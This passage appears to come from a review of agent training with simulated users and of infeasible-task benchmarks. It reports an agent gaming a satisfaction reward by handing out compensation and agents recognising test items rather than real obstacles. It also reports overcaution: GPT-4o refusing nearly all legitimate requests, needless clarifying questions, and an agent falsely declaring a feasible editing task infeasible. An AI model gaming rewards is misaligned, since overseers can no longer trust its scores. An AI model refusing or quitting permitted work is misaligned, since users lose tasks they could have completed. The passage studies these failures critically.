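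A simulated user can also supply the reward. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a food-delivery agent on the simulated customer's satisfaction rating. The agent could easily raise that rating by handing out compensation, so they deducted points for it and automatically increased the deduction whenever average spending went over budget. This closes one loophole they anticipated, but an agent could find others.

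Agents might learn fewer bad habits from a more realistic simulated user. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains its simulated user partly on human conversations, then keeps it fixed while the agent learns. But a fixed simulator still has its own habits, which an agent can find during long training. *LOGIGEN* suggests using several models as the user, with varied personalities and occasional interruptions, but it tested only variation in wording.

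### The case against more credit for stopping

An agent that gives up too easily can do more harm than one that tries and fails, because the user may believe it and abandon a task that was possible. In Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's test, an instruction to pause in doubtful cases made GPT-4o refuse nearly all the legitimate requests. Rewarding agents for stopping during training could give them the same habit, and users couldn't remove it by editing a prompt.

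Asking needless questions is a milder form of the same problem. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long underspecified tasks, flags questions that the agent has already asked or that the instruction already answers. It also flags sets of three or more questions that improve the result too little to justify them.

Agents may also learn to recognise the test items instead of the obstacles, for example that GIMP requests are often impossible or that mismatched screenshots call for a refusal. Tasks whose obstacle appears only during the work are harder to pass this way. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but 11% when it could only ask questions. *Agentic Self-Awareness* includes "trap" tasks, which look feasible until the agent is partway through, and tasks on which stopping is wrong.

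Even when a task is correctly labelled infeasible, scoring can teach an agent the wrong lesson if the agent gets credit only for giving up. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent whose developers added a feasibility rule to the software around the model. The rule is meant to stop the agent from using a script or another program to supply a feature that the requested program lacks, because the benchmark expects the agent to declare such tasks infeasible. In a test of a simplified version on 50 operating-system and GIMP tasks, the agent declared all 14 infeasible tasks infeasible and completed 33 of the 36 feasible ones.

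That excellent score shows that an agent can recognise these tasks without giving up on most of the others. But in another run, the agent looked for two photo-editing programs, darktable and RawTherapee, found neither, and declared the task infeasible, although earlier runs had completed it. Like OSWorld's "using only built-in features", the rule also blocks workarounds that users might welcome.
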